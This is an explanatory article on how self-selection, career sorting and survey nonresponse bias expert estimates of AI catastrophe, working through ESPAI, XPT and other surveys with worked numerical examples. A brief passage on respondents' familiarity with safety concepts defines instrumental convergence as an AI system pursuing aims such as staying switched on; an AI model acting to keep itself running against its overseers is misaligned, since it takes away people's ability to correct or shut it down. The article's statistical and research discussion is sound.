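# Correcting for self-selection and sampling bias in expert estimates of AI catastrophe

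## What an expert estimate of AI catastrophe measures

An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control, caused by artificial intelligence. Since the early 2010s, researchers have used surveys and forecasting tournaments to ask experts how probable such an outcome is, and many prominent people in the field have volunteered estimates. People in the industry call such an estimate p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The estimates listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from below 0.01%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

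On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), agreed publicly and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). He described the risk from existing models as low and did not explain how extinction would happen (GDN Online). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Two days later Coxon's post had over 150 million views (Fortune, 2026).

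Many critics attacked the number more than the worry behind it. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence, and that nobody has either about extinction by AI. Gold grants that such numbers can help a person compare and revise beliefs, but objects to publishing them as warnings. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the 10% "a hunch with a percent sign". The same article also turned Hubinger's "within the next decade" into "by 2030", a sign of how easily a time limit changes when people repeat a figure. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, disputed the worry itself, arguing that present systems come nowhere near the self-sustaining improvement that many extinction scenarios assume. Even the Nobel laureate Geoffrey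 Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

Part of the dispute came from people interpreting the same figure differently. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10% can be shorthand inside an AI laboratory for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. To people outside, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety saying the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

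### Probability as a degree of belief

Hubinger's 10% is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly one person believes something. Someone who gives an event a 10% probability should consider $10 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Such a bet cannot test a belief about extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. The rules of probability require a person's estimates to be consistent with one another, so extinction within ten years cannot be more probable than extinction within a hundred. But the rules do not determine the estimates themselves, so one expert can say 1% and another 50% without either making a mistake in logic.

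Other probabilities rest on records or theory that an outsider can inspect. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the example of an insurer, who counts past accidents among similar drivers, a set of comparable cases that statisticians call a reference class. For asteroid risk, researchers also use some theory. They have records of thousands of small impacts, and they extend the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to collisions larger than any yet observed. Extinction by AI has no such record and no agreed theory, and estimates based on substitute reference classes vary widely. In a self-described rough exercise, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried several reference classes and put AI's expected control over the resources humans now hold anywhere between 5% and 60%.

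### Why a one-off forecast escapes checking

We can check a weather forecaster's 10% predictions of rain by counting how often it rained on the days given that figure. If it rained on about a tenth of them, the predictions are well calibrated. This method needs many forecasts of the same kind, and people must survive to record each outcome.

By contrast, two experts might put the probability of extinction by 2036 at 10% and 1%. If people are still here in 2036, the first expert will have given that result a probability of 90% and the second 99%. The ratio is only 1.1, so an observer who began undecided between the two would move to about 52 to 48 in favour of the second. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments made forecasting a measurable skill, relies on setting a deadline and waiting. In *The problem with P(doom)*,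 Harford (2026) calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of everyone.

A good record on other questions is hard to use as evidence that a forecaster's estimate of extinction by AI is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never states a figure below 1%. They score the pair with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score. Much of that total comes from their assumption that the two forecast different sets of events, most of them not rare. If both answer identical questions, a similar calculation gives roughly 100,000, and if every question concerns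 an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000. The number of forecasts needed is therefore a smaller obstacle than finding a thousand rare events similar enough to extinction by AI that skill at forecasting them would carry over.

### Opinion and risk

A survey of experts measures what the group believes, which may differ from the actual risk. Reaching the right people and getting answers from enough of them gives a better estimate of the group's beliefs, but it doesn't make those beliefs accurate. If every AI researcher alive replied truthfully and the median answer was 5%, no sampling problem would remain, but the risk could still be 0.01% or 40%.

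Survey researchers are mostly clear that they are measuring opinion. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 with the stated aim of clarifying the distribution of opinions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the second of which gathered answers from 2,778 researchers. Grace and colleagues warn against taking experts' predictions as a reliable guide to objective truth. The survey's forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task has a narrower confidence interval in 2023 than in 2022. They explain that the larger sample gave a more precise estimate of the average respondent's view, but respondents' views had not converged.

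Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to write a best-selling novel some 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which they expected no earlier than the mid-2040s. Klainerman recounts that on the day of Coxon's post, OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid flow. The survey may have recorded opinion accurately, but that opinion was wrong by about two decades. This is one conspicuous miss among 39 tasks, and the survey's dates were those by which respondents gave a 50% chance, within a wide distribution. The miss also concerns what AI can do rather than what harm follows, so it doesn't show whether the estimates of catastrophe are too high or too low.

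Decisions about AI depend on the actual risk of catastrophe. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) sets out the usual reasoning that, with more than eight billion people alive, work that cuts the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves over eight million lives in expectation. The probability in this calculation is the actual risk, so replacing it with a survey median requires the extra assumption that the experts are roughly right.

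### Populations, errors and averages

The target population is the group whose views a survey is meant to describe, such as all AI researchers. No register of AI researchers exists, so organisers invite people from a list that rarely matches the population. The 2023 ESPAI invited researchers who had published in the previous year at any of six leading AI research venues, which left out laboratory engineers who had published nothing. Marks linked concern to seniority among employees of AI companies, while Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability that the published researchers ESPAI surveyed gave to extremely bad outcomes. Both claims can be true because they describe different populations.

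Random error comes from chance differences in who ends up in the sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Its typical size, the standard error, is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*) for a proportion *p* of *n* randomly drawn people. In ESPAI 2023, 47% of the 1,321 people who answered one question put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. The formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points and a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points either way. Four times as many replies would halve both.

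Bias is error in one direction that does not shrink as more people reply. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard almost the same question that ESPAI asked AI researchers. The audience's median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers. The paper lists several possible causes of the difference, including a self-selected audience, small changes in the question and two years of AI progress between the surveys. Surveying ten thousand more people like those in the audience would measure that audience's view more precisely, but would not bring the estimate closer to AI researchers' view.

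The choice of average also matters. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If five experts answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 8% and 14%, the median is 5% and the mean is 6%. If the last expert says 94% instead, the median is still 5%, but the mean rises to 22%. In ESPAI 2023, the question just mentioned produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. A question to all respondents about the long-run effects of advanced AI produced a median of 5% and a mean of 9% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* quotes another mean from the same survey, 14.4% within 100 years, and calls it extinction risk, although the question also covered permanent disempowerment. Someone quoting ESPAI 2023 can thus choose among 5%, 9%, 14.4% and 16.2%, all of which are correct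 figures from the survey.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 forecasters debated and revised their estimates. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with its organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, whose latest answers appear in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

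| Who answered | When | Outcome named | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within the next decade | above 10% | VandeHei and Allen |
| 1,321 published AI researchers (ESPAI) | October 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date | median 5%, mean 16.2% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI experts (XPT) | June–October 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | median 3% | Grace and colleagues |
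| Superforecasters (XPT) | June–October 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | median 0.38% | Grace and colleagues |
| Panel of AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |

The rows name different outcomes, deadlines and conditions, so they cannot be ranked directly, though some comparisons are still possible. Hubinger named the strictest outcome and the shortest deadline in the table, both of which should lower an estimate, but still gave a higher figure than the median AI expert in XPT gave for the whole century. Different definitions cannot explain that gap. A margin of error around a median describes how far the median might move with a different sample of similar experts, not how large the risk is. For the XPT experts' median of 3%, the 95% interval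 runs from 0.49% to 10%.

A reader can see in a table that estimates differ in outcome and deadline, but cannot see other distortions in a headline figure. Career self-selection occurs before any survey begins, because people's existing beliefs about AI affect whether they enter the field. Nonresponse bias occurs at the invitation stage, when those who reply hold different views from those who do not. Framing effects come last, when the wording, order or answer scale of the questions changes the answers.

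## How the choice of career sorts people by their view of the risk

A student who thinks advanced AI could end human life has a strong reason to go into AI safety research, which aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. A student who considers the idea fantasy lacks that reason and will see little wrong with capabilities research, which makes the systems more powerful. Researchers in the two fields can therefore give very different estimates of AI catastrophe even if none of them has learned anything about the risk.

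### A worked example

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 students starting their degrees, 550 put the probability of AI catastrophe at 1%, 300 at 5% and 150 at 20%. The more worried these students are, the more often they go into safety work and the less often into capabilities work.

| Estimate at the start | Students | Enter safety work | Enter capabilities work | Do something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
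| 1% | 550 | 11 (2%) | 220 (40%) | 319 |
| 5% | 300 | 15 (5%) | 90 (30%) | 195 |
| 20% | 150 | 30 (20%) | 15 (10%) | 105 |
| Total | 1,000 | 56 | 325 | 619 |
| Median estimate | 1% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Mean estimate | 5.1% | 12.3% | 3.0% | 5.5% |

Of the 56 people in safety work, 30 hold the 20% view, so the group's median is 20%. The median of the 325 people in capabilities work is 1%. Suppose nobody changes their mind, and ten years later a survey reaches everyone in both groups. A newspaper could truthfully report that the people who study the danger rate it twenty times as high as the people who build the technology. Many readers would conclude that the safety researchers had discovered something, although the gap comes entirely from views people already held on the first day of university. Sorting produces this gap even though four in five of the most worried students stay out of safety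 work and 15 of them go on to build AI systems.

Learning could produce the same survey results. If every student had the same 5.6% chance of entering safety work, whatever they believed, about 31 of the 56 entrants would start with a risk estimate of 1%, 17 with 5% and 8 with 20%. If their studies then persuaded 20 people from the lowest group and two from the middle group to raise their estimates to 20%, the final counts would again be 11, 15 and 30.

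Incentives could produce the same result. The same 22 people might move to 20%, or merely say 20%, because of their pay, their status among colleagues or their loyalty to an employer. Someone who sees only the final answers cannot tell which of these things happened, even if all 56 people reply.

### The argument for discounting safety researchers

A common-sense response to a high estimate from safety researchers is that it comes from selection, so other people should discount it. The argument needs four premises:

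1. Safety researchers give higher estimates than other people who work on AI.
2. People who already held high estimates were more likely to go into safety research.
3. This difference in entry produced the gap, and nothing that safety researchers learned afterwards did.
4. The view a person held before entering a field is no better evidence about the risk than anybody else's.

If all four are true, safety researchers' estimates deserve no special weight.

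In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, and nine of them said 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, which was the median among the published AI researchers in ESPAI 2023. ESPAI's question had no deadline, which if anything should have made its figure higher than the summit's. Some attendees explained that most of their number came from disempowerment, and one put extinction below 10%.

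One critic objected that the organisers had picked attendees partly for sharing a particular cluster of ideas, recommended memos by that cluster's most prominent members, polled the group, and then presented the result as what leaders in the field think. The critic thought the cluster covered perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that some such selection is fair at an event about existential risk, that attendees' votes soon decided which memos got prominence, and that many people had probably answered before reading any. This answers the objection about memos better than the one about invitations, because people who think powerful AI is far off, or who work on the harms of present systems, had little reason to attend. Attendees who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher estimates of catastrophe (the correlation between expected date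 and estimate was −0.25), so choosing people for one belief can also select for the other. The organisers had warned that their sample probably leaned towards people already convinced that the risks deserve attention.

The premise about views held before entry is weaker than it looks, because many people come across the arguments about AI risk years before they take a job. A student who reads them closely, finds them convincing and then applies for a safety job has learned first and self-selected second. A career survey would count the student as worried from the start, although the worry came from studying the question.

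Even if all four premises hold, the argument from selection removes a reason to think the risk is high without giving a reason to think it is low. An observer who learns that sorting produced the safety group's 20% should return to what they would have believed without hearing from that group. In the worked example, the natural choice is the 5.1% mean for all students rather than the capabilities researchers' 3.0%, which sorting has also distorted. The 5.1% isn't strong evidence either, because the students knew little about AI when they gave their answers.

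### What happened in philosophy of religion

Philosophy of religion can help in judging how much of a gap comes from selection, because researchers have measured beliefs inside and outside the field and have also asked specialists how their views changed. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) cites the PhilPapers survey of 931 professional philosophers, which David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014. Of the 47 philosophers of religion who responded, 72.3% were theists, compared with 11.6% of the other philosophers. Two later surveys found similar gaps, 73.1% against 23.9% and 60.5% against 15%. Here too, the people who have spent longest on the arguments tend to hold a view that most of their colleagues reject.

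De Cruz then surveyed 139 philosophers of religion, recruited through a mailing list and philosophy blogs, and asked in open questions why they had chosen the field and whether their religious beliefs had changed. Of these, 43.9% gave religious upbringing or identity as a reason, and 7.2% said they wanted to defend or spread their views. Seventeen had moved from religious belief to nonbelief, and 13 had moved the other way. With a net loss of only four believers, studying the field can hardly have produced a gap of some 60 points in the PhilPapers figures, so most of the gap must come from who enters the field.

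The respondents were recalling their own past, and De Cruz expects them to underreport influences that make them look less rational. The survey may also have missed philosophers who lost interest in the subject along with their faith and left the field. But selection would still be the main explanation even if the counts were far off.

De Cruz nevertheless doesn't conclude that philosophers of religion should give up their views. She relies on the philosopher Katia Vavova's principle that learning where a belief came from should reduce confidence in it only if the origin gives an independent reason to think it mistaken. A Christian upbringing may explain why someone took up the subject, but it doesn't show that they reason badly about it. By the same principle, entering the field out of worry doesn't by itself give a safety researcher a reason to lower their estimate of the risk.

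This defence concerns what one person may reasonably believe, whereas someone reading a survey must decide how much a group's agreement should count. In the worked example, the entry rates guarantee that 30 of the 56 safety researchers will agree on 20%. Each may be entitled to that belief, but their agreement adds nothing because they already held it when they joined the group. De Cruz sees a related danger inside the field, where specialists surrounded by like-minded colleagues may think their views are more widely shared than they are.

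She thinks a narrow range of options is a more serious problem than selection. Most philosophers of religion weigh Christian theism or a generic belief in one God against scientific naturalism, and ignore most other religious traditions. She compares them to someone who argues carefully for one of three answers to a puzzle, then finds that pages are missing from the book and that there were 30 answers. That person should become less confident, however good the original reasoning. A safety researcher who has thought hard about a few routes to catastrophe and a capabilities researcher who has only considered how things could go well should both worry that they have missed possibilities.

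*Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that if selection strongly shapes opinion among philosophers of religion, then the PhilPapers figures for philosophers in general can't be treated as a simple verdict on the arguments either. Similarly, in AI, the low estimates of people outside safety research need the same scrutiny as the high estimates of people inside it.

People's beliefs probably affect who leaves AI safety more than who leaves philosophy of religion. An atheist can spend a career on philosophy of religion, and 18% of De Cruz's respondents were atheists. But a safety researcher who decides that the danger is negligible loses much of the reason for the work. A survey of current safety researchers would therefore miss those who changed their minds and left.

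### Whether study changes the estimate

Learning is the main alternative to selection as an explanation, and Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for signs of it. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 111 replied, or about 10%, so nonresponse bias could be substantial. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the survey.

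Respondents rated on five-point scales how well they knew four AI safety concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. This is the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. People who knew the concept better tended to agree less that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" (correlation −0.23). Of the respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

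Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit selection, since worried people have more reason to read about AI safety. The correlation is also modest, with familiarity with the concept accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers (r² ≈ 0.05). The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine-learning concepts than the others. If the first correlation proved that ignorance of safety research causes scepticism, then by the same reasoning this one would prove that ignorance of machine learning causes worry.

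The difference between occupations was larger. When asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57. But all of Field's averages for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which implies that only seven of them answered these questions. Their answers illustrate the gap, but the group is too small, and too concentrated in one fellowship, to measure its size.

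One part of the survey could in principle separate learning from selection. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four texts: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook; a warning about technology by Bill Joy; a passage from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*; or, as a control, a magazine article that left out existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Because of the random assignment, differences between the groups afterwards can't come from people choosing texts that suit their views. Concern rose slightly, but the increase was too small to rule out chance.

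Field takes this as a sign that experts hold settled worldviews, but a short text is a weak test of learning. The excerpts took less than five minutes to read, and 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, comparing final answers would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's change is more sensitive, but it would still reveal little about how several years of research affect someone's opinion.

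### Lab employees, academics and the public

All three explanations could apply at once to employees of AI companies. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who accepted. Seven worked at frontier companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. The interviews covered whether AI will come to do AI research itself and so speed up its own improvement. The interviewers didn't ask for a probability of catastrophe, but 20 of the 25 researchers named this kind of automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

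Most of the researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research. The academics more often expected major obstacles. Asked about the subject, interviewees offered several reasons for the split:

- **Learning.** A former lab researcher said that people inside the companies had watched earlier arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false.
- **Selection.** Some lab researchers said that "deep believers" in AI tend to leave academia for the companies.
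- **Incentive.** Sceptics pointed out that the companies depend on investors and gain from exaggerating what their systems will do. Academics are under pressure in the opposite direction. A PhD student said that anyone who raises such scenarios at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal connections or the recommendations of other participants, and the interviewers sought out contrarian views, so the proportions are weak evidence about researchers in general. The interviews are more useful as a list of mechanisms people in the field have noticed, and they show that incentives can lower the level of risk an academic reports as well as raise the level a lab employee reports.

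In a much larger comparison, Anthropic's staff expected far more from AI than the public did. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI could do at least four-fifths of their current work by then. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults, surveyed in August 2026. The questions covered capabilities and work, not catastrophe, but someone who expects much stronger AI soon has more reason to consider a catastrophe possible soon.

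According to the summary, Sacher and colleagues attribute the gap to different experience of AI. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. So staff and the public seem to reason similarly about the labour market but disagree about what AI will be able to do. Staff also have unusual experience of AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Among staff, 59% said that AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work.

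Employees and the public largely agreed about what AI can already do. If daily use mainly taught employees about the abilities of current systems, the two groups should differ about the present as well as about 2030. Employees may instead have learned how fast the systems improve, as the former lab researcher described. It is just as possible that they expected rapid progress before they applied and chose the company for that reason.

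Loyalty may also contribute. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, leads the workforce through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, and that these have established shared beliefs. Employees may adopt these beliefs because they heard good arguments or out of loyalty to Amodei.

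Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes experts who forecast much faster adoption of AI than the public does, so the gap is not limited to one employer. But a comparison with all US adults changes too many things at once, including occupation, education and daily contact with AI. Engineers at other companies who use the same tools all day would be a better comparison group for testing the effect of experience. To test selection, researchers could survey people who turned down a job offer from Anthropic.

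### Sorting among the people who build AI

Selection also affects capabilities researchers. In the worked example, only 10% of the most worried students take capabilities jobs, compared with 40% of the least worried, so the mean estimate falls from 5.1% among all students to 3.0% among those who take capabilities jobs. Although sorting raises the mean among safety researchers, capabilities researchers outnumber them by almost six to one, so a survey of everyone who works on AI would give a mean of 4.3%, lower than that of the original students. Surveys of published AI researchers such as ESPAI could have the same problem, depending on how strongly real students sort themselves.

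Some evidence suggests that AI experts in general lean towards optimism. In surveys from 2024, Pew Research Center (2025) found them far more positive than the US public about AI's potential, including its effect on jobs. This could again come from selection, learning or incentive, because people who expect AI to do harm are less likely to spend a career on it, experts know more about AI, and many of them earn their living from it.

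The direction of this effect is harder to predict because an estimate combines two judgments. A person's probability of catastrophe is roughly the chance that AI becomes extremely powerful multiplied by the chance that powerful AI leads to catastrophe, ignoring catastrophes caused by weaker systems. Someone who puts these chances at 5% and 20% arrives at 1%, as does someone who is certain that AI will become extremely powerful but sees only a 1% chance that this ends badly. Both give the same survey answer, but the first thinks AI is mostly hype and has little reason to join a frontier company, while the second has a strong reason to.

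AI companies attract people who believe in the power of the technology, which raises one factor in the estimate. They also put off people who think it too dangerous to build, which lowers the other factor. Some people who hold both beliefs join anyway to try to make the technology safer. Knowing that Hubinger works at an AI company would not be enough to deduce his estimate.

So a reader who discounts safety researchers for selection should apply the same test to capabilities researchers. Applied fully, the test would exclude everyone whose career might reflect an earlier opinion about AI. In the worked example, that leaves the 619 people who did something else. Their mean of 5.5% is close to the original 5.1%, so sorting has barely changed this group's average. However, they have also learned the least about AI.

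### Data that would separate the explanations

Researchers could distinguish the three explanations by asking the same people more than once. The explanations lead to different patterns over time.

| What researchers would compare | Selection | Learning | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future safety researchers and their classmates, before entry | Safety entrants already higher | Little difference | Little difference |
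| The same people after several years in the job | Little change | Estimates move as people study | Estimates move towards what the employer rewards |
| The same people after they leave | Little change | The change lasts | The change fades |
| Public and anonymous answers | Similar | Similar | Different |

Real careers will mix these patterns, but the table shows which data to collect. The most direct method would be to ask students for their estimates before they specialise and again every few years. The sample would have to be large, because only 5.6% of students go into safety work at the entry rates in the worked example. Including 200 future safety researchers would mean recruiting about 3,600 students. The investigators would also need to start early and ask what each student has already read, or they would mistake learning before entry for selection.

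A lottery would be quicker. If a training fellowship in AI safety has more suitable applicants than places, it could fill some of the places at random and survey winners and losers a few years later. Both groups wanted to enter, so a difference in their views of the risk would come from what happened after the draw. This would separate selection from learning and incentives, but it would not separate those two from each other, because the winners would gain both knowledge and a career in the field.

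People who leave can help to separate those two. A researcher who moves out of AI keeps the knowledge but loses the salary and, over time, the colleagues. If their estimate doesn't change, incentive becomes a less likely explanation, although former employees who still hold shares in a company keep a financial stake in it. The interviews by Field and colleagues included four people who had left frontier companies, and their views on the path to automated research were mixed, but four people are too few to reveal a pattern.

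People may also choose to leave a job because their view of the risk has changed. Suppose that ten of the 30 most worried safety researchers in the worked example come to think the risk is only 1%, and that all ten quit. The mean among the 46 who remain is 10.6%, while the mean of the original 56 would be 8.9%. A survey of current safety researchers would miss the people who became less worried after studying the risk. A survey of current capabilities researchers would miss anyone who resigned out of alarm, as Coxon did from Anthropic. The most informative leavers are therefore those who left for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a layoff or a partner's move to another city, because their incentives changed but their view of the risk didn't cause them to leave.

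## Who answers the surveys, and how far a skewed sample can be corrected

Career choices affect which opinions are common in the field, and who replies to a survey can skew its results again. In ESPAI 2023, about 85% of the researchers with a working email address did not reply. If they worry more or less about AI than the respondents do, the published figures misrepresent the field.

### How ESPAI 2023 reached its respondents

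For the 2023 round of ESPAI, the research group that runs the survey, AI Impacts, listed everyone who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI or in the journal JMLR. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the numbers for how that list shrank.

| Stage | People | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at the six venues | about 21,800 | |
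| Organisers found an email address | 20,066 | 92% |
| Address worked | 18,459 | 92% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 15% |
| Reached the end of the survey | about 2,640 | 95% |

The response rate was 15% among authors with working addresses but about 13% among all authors, because some 3,300 people never received an invitation. An author who had left a university for a company since the paper appeared could easily be one of them.

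The organisers put the addresses in random order and began with a pilot. They offered payment to 1,003 people but not to another 1,003, compared response rates after four days, and then decided to pay everyone. Each respondent could take $50 as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity. Payment gives people with no special interest in the subject a reason to take part, which should reduce the share of enthusiasts in the sample.

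The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers also wrote to each author individually, announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders. Nobody could join through a shared link. By contrast, the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, whose median was in the 40% to 60% band, had chosen to attend an event they knew was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

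A 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey of this kind. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%. Larger mailings had lower rates, and the expected rate for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A team at University College London (UCL) recruited AI researchers in a similar way and collected 53% more replies than ESPAI 2023, but only 4% of the people it invited responded. The UCL team also chose its own list of researchers and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

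AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 it was still promising the results soon. The headline of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* also calls advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but does not name the survey round. The 1,580 are probably from 2024, since the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds had 352, 738 and 2,778 respondents. The 2023 round is the better one to examine closely because it has a full paper and public data.

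### Skipped questions and ignored invitations

Survey researchers distinguish item nonresponse, when a participant leaves a question blank, from unit nonresponse, when someone doesn't take part at all. Critics of ESPAI often confuse the two, because 2,778 people took part but only 1,321 answered the extinction question, whose answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

The missing 1,457 people were not shown this version of the extinction question. To fit more questions into a short survey, the organisers showed most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, and they split the extinction question into three versions with slightly different wording. Because the subsets were random, this makes the estimates less precise but does not bias them. On average, 96% of the people shown an ordinary question answered it, and the lowest rate for any such question was 90%. About 97% of all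 respondents answered the question about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, and 95% answered one of the three extinction versions.

Dropping out cannot have moved the median much either. AI Impacts considers a pessimistic case in which the 5% of respondents who left early were the least worried, and the 5% of the rest who skipped the extinction question were the next least worried. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%.

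Item nonresponse is therefore a minor problem in ESPAI. A far larger problem is that the other 15,681 people with working addresses answered no questions at all.

### How a slight difference in willingness becomes a large error

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity that shows exactly how nonresponse distorts an average:

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

The error is the respondents' average minus the average of the whole target population. The response rate is *f*, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population, a measure of how widely people disagree. The correlation between replying and opinion is ρ, which is zero if willingness to reply is unrelated to opinion and positive if people with higher estimates reply more readily.

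The identity follows from a few lines of algebra, with no assumption about how people behave. Each person gets a score of 1 for replying and 0 for not replying. The respondents' average opinion differs from everyone's average by the covariance between this score and opinion, divided by *f*. That covariance is the correlation between the two multiplied by both standard deviations. The standard deviation of the reply score is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), and dividing it by *f* gives √((1 − *f*)/*f*).

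The number of respondents doesn't appear in the formula. For ESPAI 2023, √(0.85/0.15) is about 2.4, so the error is 2.4 times the correlation times the spread of opinion. Among respondents, 38% put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10% or more. If ρ were only 0.05, that figure would be too high by almost 6 points, while the usual 95% margin of error for 2,778 randomly drawn people is 1.8 points. The 2,778 replies would then be about as accurate as 71 replies from a random sample in which everybody answered.

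A correlation of 0.05 is hard to interpret, so we can restate the problem as a ratio. Suppose worried researchers (those who say 10% or more) are *r* times as likely to reply as the others. Out of every 100 respondents, 38 are worried and 62 are not. If *r* is 2, each worried respondent represents half as many people in the field as each unworried one, so the 38 count as 19. The true share of worried researchers is then 19 out of 81 (19 + 62), or 23%. In general, this share is 0.38/(0.38 + 0.62*r*).

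The same calculation applies to the 58% of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. In the table below, *r* is the ratio between people above and below the relevant threshold, and the last column gives the matching ρ for the 10% threshold.

| *r* | True share giving 10% or more | True share giving 5% or more | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 45% | 65% | −0.06 |
| 1 | 38% | 58% | 0 |
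| 1.25 | 33% | 52% | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 29% | 48% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 23% | 41% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 17% | 31% | 0.24 |

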